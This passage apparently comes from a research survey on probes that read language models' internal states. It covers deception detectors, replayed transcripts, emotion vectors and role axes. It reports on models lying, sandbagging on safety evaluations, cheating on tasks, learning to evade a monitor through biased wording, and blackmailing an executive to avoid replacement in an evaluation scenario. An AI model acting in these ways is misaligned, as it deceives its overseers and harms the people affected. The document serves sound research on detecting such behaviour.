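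The opposite-day examples in the probe's training set offer some protection, but perhaps not against the effect of a conversation with dozens of turns. Researchers could check by recording the probability Gemma assigned to each supplied answer and testing whether the factuality score still changes among equally likely answers.

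## Do detectors built on scripted text work on what a model says by itself?

Detectors built on scripted text sometimes work on what a model says by itself. In the best-known test, a simple probe separated a large model's own deceptive replies from its honest ones almost perfectly. In later tests, similar probes often failed when the dataset changed, even if the same model wrote all the text. Even with better training data, a detector that reads one model's text through another model can assess what the text claims but has no access to what the first model was computing.

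### Why researchers write the lies themselves

To train a deception probe, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

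Developers train chat models to be honest, and researchers have found it hard to make the default assistant deceive anyone. They usually put the model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving someone or playing an assigned part. Other cases are just as hard to label. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a false reply might be sincere.

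One way to avoid having to identify a model's goal is to look for lies rather than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues in which a statement counts as a lie if the model believes it to be false. But somebody still has to establish what the model believes, and a transcript may not show it. For example, a wrong date in a biography looks the same whether the model misremembered it or made it up on purpose.

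Scripts let researchers decide in advance what each example is supposed to represent, produce as many examples as they need, and keep the wording constant. But the labels then reflect what the researchers intended, which may not match anything in the model.

### True sentences with a deceptive label

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research tried two training sets for linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contains responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

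The contrast between scripted training text and live test text is clearest for the instructed pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses this design with 306 true facts. The researchers place each fact in the assistant's turn and cut its last five words, so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. They pair each unfinished reply with two system prompts, one saying that the assistant is honest and the other that it is deceptive. They train the probe only on activations at the words of the reply, because the prompt would reveal the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a similar pair, in which "The blue whale is the..." follows either instruction.

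The "deceptive" examples therefore contain no lie. Both copies have the same reply, so the probe can't tell them apart by the reply's wording. It has to detect how the instruction changes the model's processing of the reply. Calling these examples deceptive assumes that this change amounts to a deceptive state, although the model never gets to finish the sentence.

Some evidence suggests that an instruction to lie produces a relevant state early. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) examined Llama 3.1 8B after a request to lie about the capital of Australia. The model had already partly formed the lie at the template tokens just before the reply.

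Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes in more realistic settings where Llama 3.3 70B itself behaved deceptively. In some it concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probes distinguished deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the alarm threshold set to flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies unrelated to deception, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

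They nevertheless call the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". One reason for caution is that most alarms could be false when deception is rare. If 100 of a hypothetical million replies were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The false-alarm rate could also be higher for honest replies about suspicious subjects, because the threshold came from unrelated chats.

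It is also uncertain what the probe detects. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models that had answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the right answer despite the instruction. A probe for lying should have scored these failed lies lower, but in the 27-billion-parameter model, Kumar's probe separated them from honest replies almost as well (AUROC 0.998) as it separated successful lies (1.000). Kumar concludes that the probe detects the state a deceptive prompt produces, which could be an intention to deceive or merely a trace of the prompt.

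Apollo's result is harder to dismiss in this way, because the model gives both honest and deceptive replies when it reports on its trades in the insider-trading scenario. A detector that only recognised the scenario probably couldn't tell them apart.

### When the dataset changes but the writer doesn't

An independent test in August 2026 ran Apollo's released responses, all written by Llama 3.3 70B, through five smaller Llama and Gemma models (1 to 9 billion parameters). For each model, one probe was trained on each of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested on the other two. On new examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, it was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing ranked the sandbagging replies backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157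 to 0.273.

The small models' probes were both trained and tested on the large model's text, so a switch from scripted to self-written text can't explain this drop. The probes worked well as long as the dataset stayed the same.

The drop doesn't refute Apollo's result either, because the models were much smaller and none of the training data consisted of instructed pairs. The role-playing replies were also free dialogue, whereas the sandbagging replies were multiple-choice answers. Even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 when it was both trained and tested on sandbagging. Such a small model probably couldn't recognise so many deliberately wrong answers, so its probe may have been using the format or traces of the instruction to underperform.

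In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also trained on Apollo's role-playing data and used Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models in the August test. Their AUROC on sandbagging was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the August test. They read activations from layer 15 of 32, while the August test used a layer a little over a quarter of the way up, and the two tests also kept different numbers of examples. A score of 0.606 is poor, but it is above 0.5, so the ranking isn't reversed. The reversal in the August test therefore seems to depend on the details of the analysis, and we shouldn't conclude from it that the model represents the two kinds of deception as opposites.

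Yoo and Skapars also showed that the activations contained the information a probe needed on the target datasets. They described the activations by their principal components, the directions in which the activations varied most in the role-playing data. Probes trained directly on each target dataset scored between 0.869 and 0.950 using only the first 100 components. When the researchers used labelled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 components, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-playing data, its score on sandbagging rose by 0.23. The ordinary probe had relied most on components that appeared to reflect surface features of the role-plays, such as an explicit "Yes" or "No". The researchers based this interpretation on a language model's descriptions and did not check it by intervening on the components.

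Kumar found similar failures on replies the models generated. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 3 27B. "Instructed lies" are false answers to factual questions, and MASK is a benchmark of cases where a model's answer contradicts its estimated belief.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
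| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Every probe classified its own dataset perfectly, but only one did clearly better than guessing on another dataset. Kumar tried moving the probes to the layers that worked best for the target data, but this did not help in the two larger models.

More varied training text helped with changes in style. The ordinary probe on the 27-billion-parameter model fell to chance when the replies were in pirate, formal or other unusual styles. After Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, the mean AUROC on the other four was 0.983. The signal was still present in the new styles, but the original probe's training data had been too narrow for the probe to detect it.

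A transfer test can mislead if its examples are too similar to the training examples. *Rift* (2026) reports probes that transferred perfectly between lies about different subjects, such as geography and science, in a small Qwen model. But all the lies used the same template, and the researchers warn that the probes may have learned to detect the template rather than the lies.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could explain both the good and bad results. It proposes that models have some truth directions that work across many domains and others that are specific to one. If so, a probe could transfer to many domains and still miss a new kind of lie.

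### A confound that comes with scripts

A probe trained on scripted text may partly detect how probable a statement is to the model, since chat models usually assign true statements a higher probability than false ones. When a model lies by itself, though, it has usually assigned a high probability to the words it produces. The probe could therefore do well on scripted lies but miss the model's own.

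In one test of earlier probes, von Klinski and colleagues showed models a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with examples of such answers, until the false answer to the next question became the likelier one. In another, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and supplied either "(13)", which is right but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would score the wrong answer higher. A third test concerned a character's private beliefs. Each of the eight probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests. They also report that Kretschmar and colleagues found failures to generalise in Apollo's probes.

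This confound could affect the instructed pairs. The supplied sentence is true even under the deceptive prompt, and the model may assign it a low probability because a liar would be unlikely to say it. The "deceptive" label would then coincide with improbable text. Cutting off the last five words should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

### Edited sentences and real mistakes

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) tests scripted training data more directly, by studying hallucinations. The researchers had Llama 2 13B summarise news articles, reply in conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked anything in its responses that the source didn't support, and the researchers call these errors "organic".

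They also assembled synthetic errors from text the model hadn't written. For the news task, they used reference summaries that people had edited to contain mistakes. For the other two tasks, they kept the reference reply and altered the source so that the two no longer matched. They trained probes on either kind of error and tested them on the model's own errors.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught. The last column shows the score from random guessing at the most favourable rate.

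| Task | Trained on the model's own errors | Trained on synthetic errors | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The probes trained on synthetic errors did worse on all three tasks. On restaurant descriptions they did no better than guessing, although they scored 0.99 on other synthetic examples. A developer who tested only on synthetic errors would have thought the detector was almost perfect.

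The datasets again differ in more than authorship. People who insert errors deliberately tend to choose different ones from those that models make. The synthetic set of news summaries was also smaller and annotated under different rules. The researchers matched training set sizes for the other two tasks, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the drop there. In those tasks, probes trained on the model's own errors scored 0.90 and 0.94 on synthetic errors, only 0.05 below probes trained on synthetic errors. Training on the model's own errors therefore carried over to synthetic ones better than the reverse.

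The origin of an error can also matter when researchers train the model itself, but with the opposite result. In a 2026 experiment, Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1 to admit to wrong answers that were either its own or ones it had never given. Training on answers it had never given produced honesty that carried over better to new tasks, but the model then got wrong 48% of the factual questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 11% after training on its own answers. The experiment measured the effects of training on the model's behaviour and did not test whether a probe correctly reads text the model didn't write.

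### The author's state and the reader's assessment

CH-Wang and colleagues also ran Llama 2 13B's replies through the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and trained probes on those models' activations. They found no statistically significant difference in how well probes on the three models detected the errors, so a probe evidently doesn't need the activations of the model that made the mistake.

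A probe built on scripted text measures what a model computes about the text while reading it, which can differ from what the writing model computed while producing it. When a model reads its own output in the original context, the activations are the same as when it wrote the text, so a high score can't show whether the probe depends on the model's assessment of the text or its state while writing.

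Obeso and colleagues trained detectors on five chat models, and the detectors worked almost as well on the other models' text as on their own model's. The remaining differences suggest that the detectors mostly measured the reading model's assessment of the text. Detectors on larger models did better whichever model had written the text, though they also had more trainable parameters, which may account for some of their advantage. All the detectors did worse on text by larger models than on text by smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller one doesn't know and so can't confirm. This pattern is easier to explain if the detectors depend on the reading model's knowledge than if they recover the author's own uncertainty.

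The labels lead to the same conclusion because they record whether Claude found support for a detail on the web, not whether the detail's author believed it. A detector can score perfectly on them without containing any information about the author's beliefs.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) probe a model that reads another model's answer and generates no text itself. This "observer", a model with 3 to 14 billion parameters, receives a source passage, a question and the answer as plain text. A linear probe on its activations estimates whether the answer contains anything that the passage doesn't support. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had already introduced a similar arrangement, called the "observer paradigm".

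With four observers, the probes had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on answers written by six models, including GPT-4. The researchers also retrained the probes without one of the six writers and tested them on that writer's answers. They reported that this lowered the AUROC by no more than about 0.02. They didn't train a probe on any writer's own activations for comparison, so we can't tell from the study whether those would have contained extra information.

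The observers' activations held more information than their answers did. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same models directly whether any part of an answer lacked support, every model's AUROC was at least 0.166 lower than the probe's. The researchers used one untuned prompt, so better prompting might narrow the gap.

This method works because the observer has both texts and can check whether one supports the other, without knowing why the writer added an unsupported claim. Even a perfect version of this detector would therefore treat a deliberate fabrication and an honest mistake alike. In a replay, the other writer's text appears in the observer's own turn instead, but this gives the observer no more information about the writer.

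### One false sentence and three models

Suppose a user asks two models for the capital of Australia, and both reply, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Model A gives this answer because it has learned the wrong capital. Model B has learned that the capital is Canberra but gives the same answer because its developers fine-tuned it to mislead users about geography. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines an incorrect answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one, so only Model B has lied.

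A researcher now replays both conversations into model C, which has also learned that the capital is Canberra. C's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens. Both are the same in the two conversations, so any probe on C gives them the same score. If the probe's output means "false", it is right both times, but if it means "lie", it is right about B and wrong about A. A better probe can't help, because the activations it would have to separate are identical.

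It is easy to confuse a false statement with a lie here. Like B, C has the right answer available while its turn contains the wrong one. A lie detector that responds to this conflict could flag both conversations when run on C, and the researcher might take that as evidence about the authors.

The text can carry some information about its author. Suppose that half of all such false replies are lies, that liars add the word "definitely" 40% of the time, and that mistaken models add it 10% of the time. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reply with "definitely" is a lie is

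0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

Without the word, it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.45) = 0.4. A probe on C could learn to use this clue. But once we know the text *x*, C's activations *h* add nothing further about the author:

*P*(lie | *x*, *h*) = *P*(lie | *x*)

C may detect clues much better than a person can, but only clues that are in the text. If liars and mistaken models chose their words the same way, the best possible estimate would stay at 50%.

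Adding context to the replay can help. If B had lied because of a system prompt, the researcher could include that prompt, and C's activations would then differ between the two conversations. But the difference would come from C reading an instruction to lie, and Kumar's failed lies show that a model may not follow such an instruction.

In the example, B's reason for lying is in its weights, so the conversation doesn't contain it. The model that misleads users named Alice is similar, because a transcript would include the name and a wrong answer but not the connection between them. Replaying the conversation into the model B was fine-tuned from wouldn't help, since fine-tuning changed the weights. The researcher would have to replay the full token sequence into B itself, which would recover the activations B had when it lied, apart from rounding.

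Even with the weights of the model that wrote a text, it may be hard to tell whether the model was concealing something. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. A reader can't tell from one harsh summary whether the applicant deserved it. A researcher might find from the model's activations that nationality had influenced the wording, but would still have to work out whether the model was concealing its reasons or had only learned to write more harshly about some people.

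## What does a replayed reading say about a model's beliefs, emotions or character?

A replayed reading is good evidence of how a model represents the current text and its speaker. It is weaker evidence of the model's beliefs or character, and it can't show that the model feels anything.

By the end of the chakras conversation, the factuality probe ranked false answers about chakras above true ones. Gemma might have come to believe the assistant's claims, or it might have been playing a character who believes them. It might also have been representing what counts as true within the conversation, or the probe might have stopped measuring factuality.

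### Belief, role-play, comprehension or probe failure

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, because Gemma's readings swung back and forth in the scripted argument and a belief shouldn't depend on whose turn it is to speak. They also note that the readings partly recovered after one self-critical reply, that stories changed them little, and that the live and replayed conversations were similar.

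The similarity fits role-play, but the other explanations predict it too. If a long conversation can persuade Gemma of something, it could do so whether Gemma or Claude wrote the assistant's half. If Gemma represents what the text claims, its representations would be similar because both versions make much the same claims. A probe trained on short prompts is equally far from its training data 20 turns into either version. The similarity is mainly evidence against the idea that the inversion happens only when the model has chosen the words itself.

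The other results separate the explanations somewhat better.

| Explanation | Readings swing with the speaker | Stories change little | General facts stay readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Hard to explain | Expected | Expected |
| Role-play | Expected | Expected | Expected if the character knows them |
| Comprehension | Expected if the latest claims count most | Expected only if the model marks the claims as fiction | Expected |
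| Probe failure | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Role-play fits the results best, but we can imagine a character who knows or denies whatever the results require. A separate measurement of the role Gemma had taken on would make this explanation more convincing. Comprehension fits almost as well, since a good reader also keeps track of who is claiming what and whether a passage is fiction.

A failing probe could produce almost any pattern of readings. Probe failure can also occur alongside any of the other explanations, because it is a fault in the measuring tool. Lampinen and colleagues discuss it as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Earlier research had found directions whose apparent meaning changed from one dataset to another, and the Gemma experiments show that it can also change within a single conversation.

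Ravfogel and colleagues, cited by Lampinen and colleagues, argue from experiments in artificial settings that truth directions can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Representing which kind it is reading helps a model predict text. A factuality probe might therefore partly detect whether a claim fits its surroundings, and a claim about healing chakras fits well after 20 turns of mysticism. But if Gemma had represented the whole conversation as false, it should also have treated false statements about physics as fitting in, and its readings on general facts mostly held up. If this explanation is right, the representation must be specific to a topic.

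Lampinen and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann's 2024 paper *Still no lie detector for language models* on the failure of linear methods to identify models' beliefs faithfully. Its subtitle refers to both empirical and conceptual roadblocks. The inverted probe failed empirically, since it worked in one context but not in another. Even a probe that never failed would leave a conceptual problem, because researchers have to decide what counts as a model's belief before they can check whether the probe detects it.

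It is reasonable to expect a belief to affect more than the answer to a direct question. If Gemma had come to believe that a blocked chakra can break a bone, this should also influence its advice to someone with a broken arm, even when the request comes from outside the role-play's script. Lampinen and colleagues asked only yes/no questions. Any such belief would also last only as long as the context, because a replay doesn't change the weights. Lampinen and colleagues therefore leave open whether these "beliefs" are a fundamental change in the model's representations or a reflection of its current role.

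### How to build an emotion vector

Emotions raise the same problem, because a model can represent sadness without being sad itself. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, 1,200 per emotion across 100 topics, and told it to convey the emotion without naming it.

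The researchers then ran the model over the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. The vector for an emotion *e* is

*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*

where *m*ₑ is the average for stories about that emotion and *m* is the average across all the emotions. They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, and removed the main directions of variation in those from every vector. An activation's projection onto the finished vector gives a score for, say, "desperate".

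Although Sonnet wrote the stories, Sofroniew and colleagues describe them as off-policy. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the researchers fed the stories back through the model to record its activations. The vectors therefore come from a kind of replay. The researchers got very similar vectors when they presented each story as the assistant's answer to a user's request.

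The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varied between prompts. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" score just before Claude's reply increased and the "calm" score fell.

### Whose emotion is it?

These scores mostly follow the text at each point. Sofroniew and colleagues used a format that puts the word "Assistant" and a colon before each reply. They tested eight prompts where they expected the reply to express a different emotion from the user's. The scores at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores over the next 20 tokens, which Sonnet generated itself. For scores at the end of the user's message, the correlation was 0.59. The model therefore seems to switch from the user's emotion to the one its reply will express.

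To separate the speakers, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They made vectors for each speaker's emotions during both speakers' turns. The vector for the AI's sadness while the AI was speaking closely resembled the one for the human's sadness while the human was speaking. Both were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the listener's sadness. The pattern held when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

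Sonnet distinguishes the current speaker from the other one, but the researchers found no significant sign of separate vectors for the assistant and the user. A vector of this kind should register melancholy whether a researcher puts Claude's melancholy words in Gemma's turn or the user's, so labelling the words as Gemma's own doesn't make the score a measure of Gemma's mood.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in the model, like the sadness that usually stays with a person after bad news even while they talk about something else. They trained a linear classifier on dialogues where characters hid their emotions or discussed unrelated subjects. Choosing among 15 emotions, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time on new examples of the five kinds of dialogue it was trained on, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the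 highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, or the model might retrieve the emotion through attention only when it is needed.

Goodfire made similar measurements in a setting where comprehension is the obvious explanation. Its researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B simple stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate six emotions "in the story thus far" from 0 to 10. Separately, they recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence, without asking anything, and fitted a curved surface to them. As the mood of a story changed, the activations traced a path across the surface.

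Goodfire interprets the path as the model keeping track of the story, which is enough to explain the experiment's results. Llama's activations could move towards fear when a character enters a dark forest because the next sentence will probably express fear. Story tracking is also enough to explain Sonnet's scores on a supplied story. To show that an emotion representation affects what the assistant does, researchers have to let the model act.

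### From reading about desperation to blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues used transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios. Sonnet had generated the assistant's turns, so they were on-policy, though the user messages and documents came from elsewhere. For each vector, the researchers ranked the transcripts by their average score on the assistant's turns and examined the top 50.

In one scenario, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex discovers that the company is about to restrict it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The score on the "desperate" vector first jumps when the model reads an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair private. It rises again during Alex's own reasoning, when Alex notices that seven minutes remain and decides to blackmail Kyle. The score therefore rises both when the model reads a supplied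 email about someone else and when it makes a decision itself, so the score alone doesn't show which of these is happening.

Steering adds causal evidence. The researchers shifted the activations along a vector by 5% of their average size and counted how often Alex resorted to blackmail in a version of the scenario where a new AI system was about to replace it.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
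| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The blackmail test used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too likely to recognise the test and never blackmailed anyone. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad. Strong steering towards "angry" made Alex tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

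Unlike the earlier scores, these results show that the directions can influence behaviour, but they don't establish that the desperation belongs to the assistant. The researchers steered throughout the evaluation, so they may also have changed how the model represented Kyle's emails. If Kyle seemed more desperate, the model might have treated him as an easier target.

Steering can also affect a model without showing in the text. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, Sonnet cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered strongly towards it. Some of the transcripts produced by steering towards "desperate" still read as calm and methodical. Replaying one of these without the steering vector would probably give a lower "desperate" score than the original run, even though every word was the same.

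### The Assistant Axis

The role-play explanation of Gemma's inversion needs a measure of how far a model has moved from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides one for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They chose 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of a language model. Each model then answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model discarded the answers that didn't sufficiently express the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all the words of the remaining answers. They did the same for 1,200 answers in the default character. The axis is

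*A* = *d* − *r*

where *d* is the average for the default assistant and *r* is the average across the roles that the model fully adopted. The models wrote all these answers themselves, under the prompts that called for them, so the axis comes from on-policy text.

Lu and colleagues also analysed how the roles differed, without specifying in advance what to look for. The roles varied most along a direction close to the Assistant Axis, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

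They then measured where conversations fell along the axis. Frontier models, rather than humans, played the users. The target models wrote their own replies without a system prompt, so the conversations were on-policy. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The target models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI and self-awareness.

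Models can move back toward the assistant end as well as away from it. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. A request for a checklist kept a model near the assistant end, while a demand to describe what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out" moved it away. In one conversation, Qwen began as an information broker for insider traders and returned to the assistant range after several practical questions. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had consistently answered earlier harmful requests.

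These readings alone can't separate a model's character from the text it is reading. The researchers average activations over the words of a reply, so mystical wording could itself affect where a mystical reply falls on the axis. A replay might give a similar position whether or not the model would have written those words. Lu and colleagues ran one replay, passing the chat-tuned Gemma 2's answers through its base model. The main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models, and the researchers infer that the base model already had them. But both models were reading the same text, so differences within the text could account for some of the agreement.

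Interventions again strengthen the case. When the researchers steered base models towards the assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models more often described therapists and consultants, and less often someone with a religious purpose. Steering chat-tuned models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on other identities. At the extreme, Llama and Gemma wrote in mystical, theatrical prose.

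Lu and colleagues also tested a way of keeping a model from moving too far. If *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, *h* the activation and τ the lowest position allowed, they replace *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. An activation at position 2 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3 units of *v* and brings it up to 5. An activation at position 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0, so it doesn't change. Applying this formula in several layers reduced harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. The researchers also sent the user messages from individual conversations to the restricted model, which wrote new replies. In one conversation, the unrestricted Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that the model was awakening, but the restricted version did not.

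A model's position on the axis shows little about which character it has adopted. "Angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Across all roles, the correlation between a reply's position and the rate of harmful answers in the next turn was 0.39 to 0.52.

Shanahan's conversation about consciousness is the kind that moved these models furthest, so Gemma 3 may well have moved along a similar axis during the replay. Nobody has yet reported both a model's position on the axis and its factuality margin for the same conversation. If the margin inverted only after the model had moved away from the assistant end, the role-play explanation would have evidence beyond the margin itself.

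### What a role keeps from the assistant

A single axis can't show which parts of the assistant remain when a model takes on a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts among the features that sparse autoencoders find. They compared Gemma 3 4B when it was in its default character, playing one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or writing stories about characters. The model generated 50 tokens for each of 42,500 prompts.

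The researchers kept features that were consistently active and whose activity differed between settings, then steered with each one to identify what it did. Steering with some of them made Gemma act like the assistant when it was supposed to be someone else. One made the characters validate the user's feelings, and it was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the default assistant and for each of the four roles, including the dog. Another introduced the idea of being an artificial system, and was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the role. Most of these assistant-like features were active in no more than 2.2% of the story samples.

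Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role adds to the assistant rather than replacing it, while a character in a story lacks this shared core. The experiment's design may exaggerate this contrast. In the default and role-play settings, a user wrote an emotional message, often word for word the same one. In the story setting, the user only asked for a story, so a feature for comforting people may have been inactive because the user didn't need comforting.

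They also found two features that separate immersed writing from the assistant's detached voice, and they call the associated state Immersive Simulation Mode. Both features were active in every sample where the user asked for a story and in most role-play samples, but in only 7.7% and 4.3% of default samples. Suppressing the features made Gemma describe how it would portray a character instead of speaking as one. In default samples, the features became active most often when users expressed stress or anger.

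This could explain why stories changed Gemma's factuality readings less than role-plays did. After a role-play, the next question goes to the speaker who just made the claims, and that speaker still has much of the assistant in it. After a story, the question goes to the assistant who told it rather than to the character who made the claims.

The connection is uncertain because Danilov and colleagues studied the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, and Lampinen and colleagues saw little reliable change on topic questions at that size. A model can apparently enter an immersed state without its factuality readings inverting, unless the two studies' results differ because of the conversations they used. Danilov and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for Llama 3.1 8B, though it entered the immersed state gradually over several turns, while Gemma entered it at once.

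In one control, the researchers had Gemma continue an opening that a model had written, instead of asking it for a story. One of the two immersion features was still active in every sample, but the other was active in only 20.5%. Part of the state therefore seems to depend on the request that started the story, and replaying an excerpt without that request may not reproduce that part.

### Simulation and enaction

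Many of these results fit the view that a language model is a simulator, which can produce any of the characters in its training data but has no particular identity of its own. On this view, training makes the chat format call up one of these characters, the assistant, but the model doesn't especially identify with it. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace the view to Janus (2022) and to Shanahan, who also worked on the Gemma replays.

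Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that training changes how a model treats the assistant's words. Developers usually train a chat model only on those words, and often choose them because they succeed at a task or please people, not because they are likely. The model might then treat the words as its own actions, which will shape what it reads next. They call this "enaction". An enacting model should recognise when it is acting, plan its replies more firmly, and keep its predictions narrow so that random word choices don't throw it off.

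The two views imply different results for a replay. If the model simulates characters, a scripted assistant is one more character to predict, so live and scripted conversations should give similar readings when the character and the claims are similar. Any remaining differences should come from the wording. If the model enacts the assistant, it should respond differently when somebody else's words appear in its turn, because they conflict with what it was going to do. Measurements of its plans and confidence would then be the least likely to carry over from a script to ordinary use.

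The factuality results fit the simulator view, but models' lower entropy on their own text fits enaction. This entropy difference grew with model size, from almost none at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. If enaction explains the difference, replays should become less faithful as models grow, and the close match between live and replayed conversations in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma may not hold for a much larger model.

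Enaction, if it occurs, isn't limited to the assistant character. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models answer as pirates, each model's entropy was lowest on the pirate text it had written itself. The reduction was largest for the default character, though, so the assistant seems to have a privileged position.

The other measurements are also mixed. Sonnet's emotion vectors work the same way for any speaker, as they would if the model were a simulator. The assistant's features persist when Gemma plays a role, which is harder to explain if the assistant is just one character among many. A model could do both, simulating what a character thinks and feels while also detecting whether the character's words are ones it would have produced itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't claim to know how a model detects this, but they suggest it may use its writing style, its usual character traits, a stored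 plan or a mixture of these.

### A functional state and a feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of the emotion drive this behaviour. The steering results support this claim about behaviour, but they don't show whether Claude has subjective experience in such a state. Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions do not imply that it does.

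Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's emotions affect the performance. The comparison explains how a representation of someone else's emotion could influence what the model does. It is less helpful for deciding whether the model feels anything, because a human actor has feelings to draw on and we don't know whether a model does.

The inverted readings on consciousness are also poor evidence that a model has experiences. The readings on chakras inverted too, and that doesn't show that chakras heal bones. A reading about experience isn't more trustworthy just because it is about the model itself. Gemma's reading before the conversation, which favoured "No", is equally poor evidence that Gemma has no experiences, because developers' training could have produced that answer whether or not it has them.

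A replay alone can't test even the functional claim that the state drives behaviour. If a researcher replays the blackmail transcript into the same snapshot of Sonnet, with the full context, the "desperate" score will be the same apart from rounding, and the state will still influence the model's predictions for the next word. But those predictions no longer determine what Alex does, because the transcript already contains every word of the email to Kyle. To find out whether the state still drives behaviour, the researcher would have to stop the replay before the email and let Sonnet write it again.

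## How can an experiment separate what was said from who wrote it?

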